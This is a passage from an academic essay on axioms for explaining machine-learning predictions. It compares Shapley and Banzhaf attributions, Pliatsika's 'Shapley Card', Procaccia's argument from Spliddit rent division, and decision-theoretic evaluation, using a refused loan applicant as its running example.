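We could also use axioms to describe what each method guarantees, rather than treat them as requirements. Sarpong and Commey give three reasons for comparing methods by their axioms, and none depends on the axioms being intuitive. First, a proof about a method holds for any dataset. Second, axioms show why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the median correlation between different methods' feature rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it is usually meaningless to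 ask which ranking is correct, because choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. Third, axioms can show when methods that look different are nearly the same. For example, one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients as the changes in the input get smaller.

Gevaert and Saeys develop this approach for methods that work by removing features. They show that three choices define any such method: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results into attributions. They then prove which choices are sufficient for particular guarantees, so users can pick a method that provides the guarantees they need.

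The Banzhaf value, which Gevaert and Saeys describe alongside the Shapley value, is an example of such a choice. It gives all subsets equal weight when it averages a feature's marginal contributions. As a result, it violates completeness, but it satisfies 2-efficiency, an axiom requiring that if two players merge into one, the merged player gets the sum of what they got separately. This matters if the lender buys Dana's credit history from two agencies. With one copy, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both divide her original 60 points into 40 for income and 20 for credit history. With two copies and the conditional value function, their results differ.

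| Method, with two copies | Income | Credit history (both copies) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 43.3 | 16.7 | 60 |
| Banzhaf value | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The Shapley value keeps the total at 60 but reduces credit history's share. The Banzhaf value keeps credit history's share at 20, but its attributions add up to more than the difference they are supposed to explain. A developer who knows which axiom each method satisfies can choose between these defects without deciding which axiom is true of explanations in general.

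The drawback is that people have to understand the descriptions. Someone might take 2-efficiency to mean that copies never affect credit history's share, but with a third copy the combined Banzhaf share falls to 15. The null-player axiom causes similar misunderstandings. A developer who can study the definitions can manage these risks, but Dana doesn't choose the lender's method and is unlikely to read a list of its mathematical properties.

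Descriptions also don't show which guarantees are worth having. Any method satisfies countless conditions, and someone has to choose which ones to state. Gevaert and Saeys, for example, describe their functional axioms as "intuitive" guarantees of how a method behaves. This is a more modest use of intuition, since a guarantee can be easy to understand without being something every explanation needs. But this approach drops the claim that every explanation should satisfy the axioms rather than justifying it.

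### Stating the question first

Pliatsika wants whoever produces an explanation to establish the reader's question first, and then use it to choose the comparison group, the outcome to explain, the features to include, and the way to fill in missing features. On this view, the purpose of an explanation is a formal input to the calculation, like the model and the case.

In Pliatsika's example, an invented survival show answers each of its 28,000 applicants with "no", "maybe" or "yes". Applicants with a muscle score of 50 or less get a "no", and those above 100 get a "yes". Between those scores, men get a "maybe", while women get a "maybe" only if their height score is above 50. One woman has a muscle score of 91 and a height score of 47, so she gets a "no". Her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe".

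The standard SHAP settings compare her with all applicants and rank her muscle score as the most important feature. Pliatsika instead explains whether the answer is "maybe", and compares her with applicants who got that answer. Her muscle score then contributes nothing, and the main reason for the decision is that she is a woman. This answers the agent's question much better, because her muscle score was already high enough for a "maybe". It could also affect whether the agent considers the decision discriminatory. Both explanations satisfy Shapley's axioms.

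Pliatsika would have every explanation come with a "Shapley Card", which discloses these choices to the reader. For Dana's refusal, it might look like this:

| Item on the card | Dana's explanation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To tell a refused applicant why she was refused |
| Person explained | Dana |
| Model | The lender's scoring model |
| Outcome explained | The score in points |
| Comparison group | Applicants who only just passed |
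| Features | Income, credit history, postcode |
| Missing features | Filled in from other applicants at random |
| Other details | Exact calculation, no sampling error |

The card would show choices that an attribution alone hides. Dana could see, for example, whether the lender had compared her with all applicants or only with approved ones. Pliatsika considers the objection that one standard configuration would be easier for readers and allow comparisons between models, and replies that it would also fix a standard question, which may not be the one the reader asked. Another objection is that knowing how the features cause one another would settle which configuration to use. Pliatsika replies that someone would still have to choose the comparison group and the outcome.

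The more serious problem is that nobody has a reliable way to translate questions into settings. In another of Pliatsika's examples, a 28-year-old federal employee with an associate's degree wants to know how a higher degree would affect her salary. Comparing her with colleagues who have at least the same degree gives education much more importance than comparing her with the whole population. But neither comparison shows what would happen if she went back to college, because the attribution only divides up a model's prediction. A card could be completed correctly and still accompany an answer to the wrong question. Pliatsika recognizes this gap and calls for new measures of whether an explanation answers what the user asked.

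A card also doesn't stop a lender from choosing settings that make its decision look fair. Pliatsika calls for research on which settings can be manipulated. Agreeing on the question and the comparison group before computing anything would help, because then the lender couldn't try several groups and report the most flattering result.

### Axioms that people can check

In *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, Procaccia (2019) argues that the main role of axioms in practice should be to explain an outcome to the people who have to live with it. Economists usually choose axioms to convince whoever designs or adopts a procedure.

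His best example is dividing the rent of a shared apartment on Spliddit, a website that he helped to create. The site uses an axiom called envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's room at that room's price. One tenant might see these figures:

| Room | Tenant's valuation | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master bedroom (assigned) | $535 | $290 | $245 |
| Basement | $64 | $554 | −$490 |
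| Second floor | $401 | $156 | $245 |

The tenant can see from their own valuations that no other room would have been a better deal, without knowing how the algorithm works. Spliddit doesn't apply envy-freeness to every problem. If two people want one indivisible object and no money changes hands, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other, so the site uses a weaker axiom for dividing goods.

Procaccia thinks the axioms of voting theory do much worse. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a winning candidate still win if some voters rank that candidate higher and change nothing else. An explanation based on this axiom would require voters to think about an election that didn't happen. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) gives a way to measure this difficulty. It classifies voting axioms by dimensionality, which is the number of situations each constraint relates to one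 another.

The same idea applies to Shapley's axioms. Completeness, the null-player axiom and symmetry each concern a single game, so Dana could check them in her own explanation. She could add up the attributions and confirm that her phone brand gets zero. Additivity relates three games, so Dana can't check it with only one score.

The axioms she can check don't explain her numbers, because they allow 45 and 15 as well as 40 and 20. The lender could show her how additivity splits her score into simpler parts, but that wouldn't explain why income and credit history should share the 20-point bonus equally. A model with many features could also have thousands of such parts.

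Procaccia's argument also depends on the axiom addressing what people want, which axioms for explaining models often don't do. Tenants want a good room at a good price, and envy-freeness directly concerns that. Dana wants a loan, and knowing that her attributions add up doesn't help her. *Camels, Dummy, and the Importance of Context* makes a related point about designing economic procedures. It uses the dummy axiom to illustrate how axioms can be meaningless in practice, and argues that practitioners are more likely to support a design whose axioms are relevant to their situation.

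People may like an explanation that is not a good one. Procaccia believes that the explanations on Spliddit make people more likely to accept the results, but he admits that his evidence is anecdotal. The site had more than 124,000 users by April 2018, but that could equally be because it was useful and free. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) takes up his argument and calls for research on which fairness axioms people perceive as fair. Such research would show which axioms people accept. But in rent division the tenant is the authority on what each room is worth to them, whereas people can be wrong about what a model did. An axiom could therefore lead to explanations that satisfy refused applicants more but still hide why they were refused.

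### The reply on behalf of intuition

A defender of intuition can reply that all of these alternatives depend on judgement too. In the biopsy example, somebody decided that leaving a sick patient without a biopsy is no worse than leaving a healthy patient without one. Under that assumption, the doctor should wait to do a biopsy until the disease is more than 90% likely. Few doctors would accept that rule for a treatable cancer, and no experiment with explanations would reveal the mistake, because it would score the results with the same utilities.

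The framework's recourse example has a similar problem. It gives an applicant the highest possible utility for finding any set of features that would produce the desired score, however hard they are to acquire. Advice to a 65-year-old to become 59 could therefore receive the highest utility. We can easily fix this by adding a penalty for each change, but we notice the problem only because the result seems absurd, and critics found fault with the axioms in the same way.

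Hullman and colleagues partly address this in their 2026 revision, which replaces the fixed utilities in the biopsy example with a threshold, $\varepsilon$. They also propose calculating the value of an explanation for every possible threshold and reporting the lowest value. This protects against choosing a convenient threshold, but it can be too strict. If every patient's risk is between 5% and 95%, a doctor with a threshold of 99% never performs a biopsy, and the records are worth nothing. The lowest value is then zero even if the records are very useful at the thresholds doctors use. Somebody still has to judge which thresholds are reasonable.

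Many uses of explanations also have no outcome to measure. The framework requires a fact that could settle whether a decision was right, but a lender often never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not find out whether the patient was ill. Other purposes don't involve such a decision. If we explain a refusal because respect for the applicant requires it, the explanation can succeed even if the applicant does nothing with it. Hullman and colleagues accept that decision theory may be the wrong tool for some choices, such as investing in an unusual start-up, where past data may be a poor guide.

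In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) describe axioms as rhetorical devices, meaning honest arguments that would also persuade the person making them. They argue that axioms can partly take the place of data when economists can't test a theory, for example because the stakes are too high to reproduce in a laboratory. The same could be true of explanations we owe people out of respect. But Gilboa and colleagues add that axioms which are compelling in some contexts are not compelling in others. Their argument therefore supports using a plausible axiom where we have considered the context and lack better evidence, but not extending it to every explanation.

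### Judging a case and judging a rule

Since nobody can avoid judgement, it is more useful to ask what people are judging. Endriss and Schmidtlein quote the economist William Thomson's definition of an axiom as "the mathematical expression of some intuition" about how a procedure should behave in certain situations. The intuition is about those situations, but the axiom applies to every case that fits its formal terms. Honegger, for example, illustrated separability with house prices, but as written the axiom also covers Maria and Paul, whose explanations shouldn't differ.

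A judgement about one use of explanations is more likely to be right than a judgement about all uses. A doctor who puts a number on how bad it is to miss a cancer has probably seen what happens to such patients, and other doctors can dispute the number. If the number is wrong, it harms only the decisions that rely on it. Someone who says that all explanations must be additive is making a claim about uses they have never encountered, and a single use for which the claim is wrong refutes it.

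The difference is one of degree, because a utility function for biopsies is itself a rule that covers every patient in the clinic. The 2026 revision notes that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients, so even this rule may be too broad. Judgements about particular cases can also be badly wrong, as when people reject an accurate explanation because it mentions punctuation. Reflective equilibrium, which adjusts rules and judgements about cases to fit each other, is still sensible, but it works better when the rule covers few enough kinds of case that somebody can examine examples of each.

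We also have a good reason not to judge every case separately. A lender who could choose a new comparison group for each case could compare Dana with all applicants when that made her refusal look generous and with successful applicants when that made it look inevitable. A rule that fixes the comparison group in advance prevents this, even if another group would occasionally be more informative. To protect Dana, the rule only has to cover refusal letters, not medical diagnoses or a developer's debugging tools. Whoever writes it can test it on a varied sample of refusal letters before adopting it.
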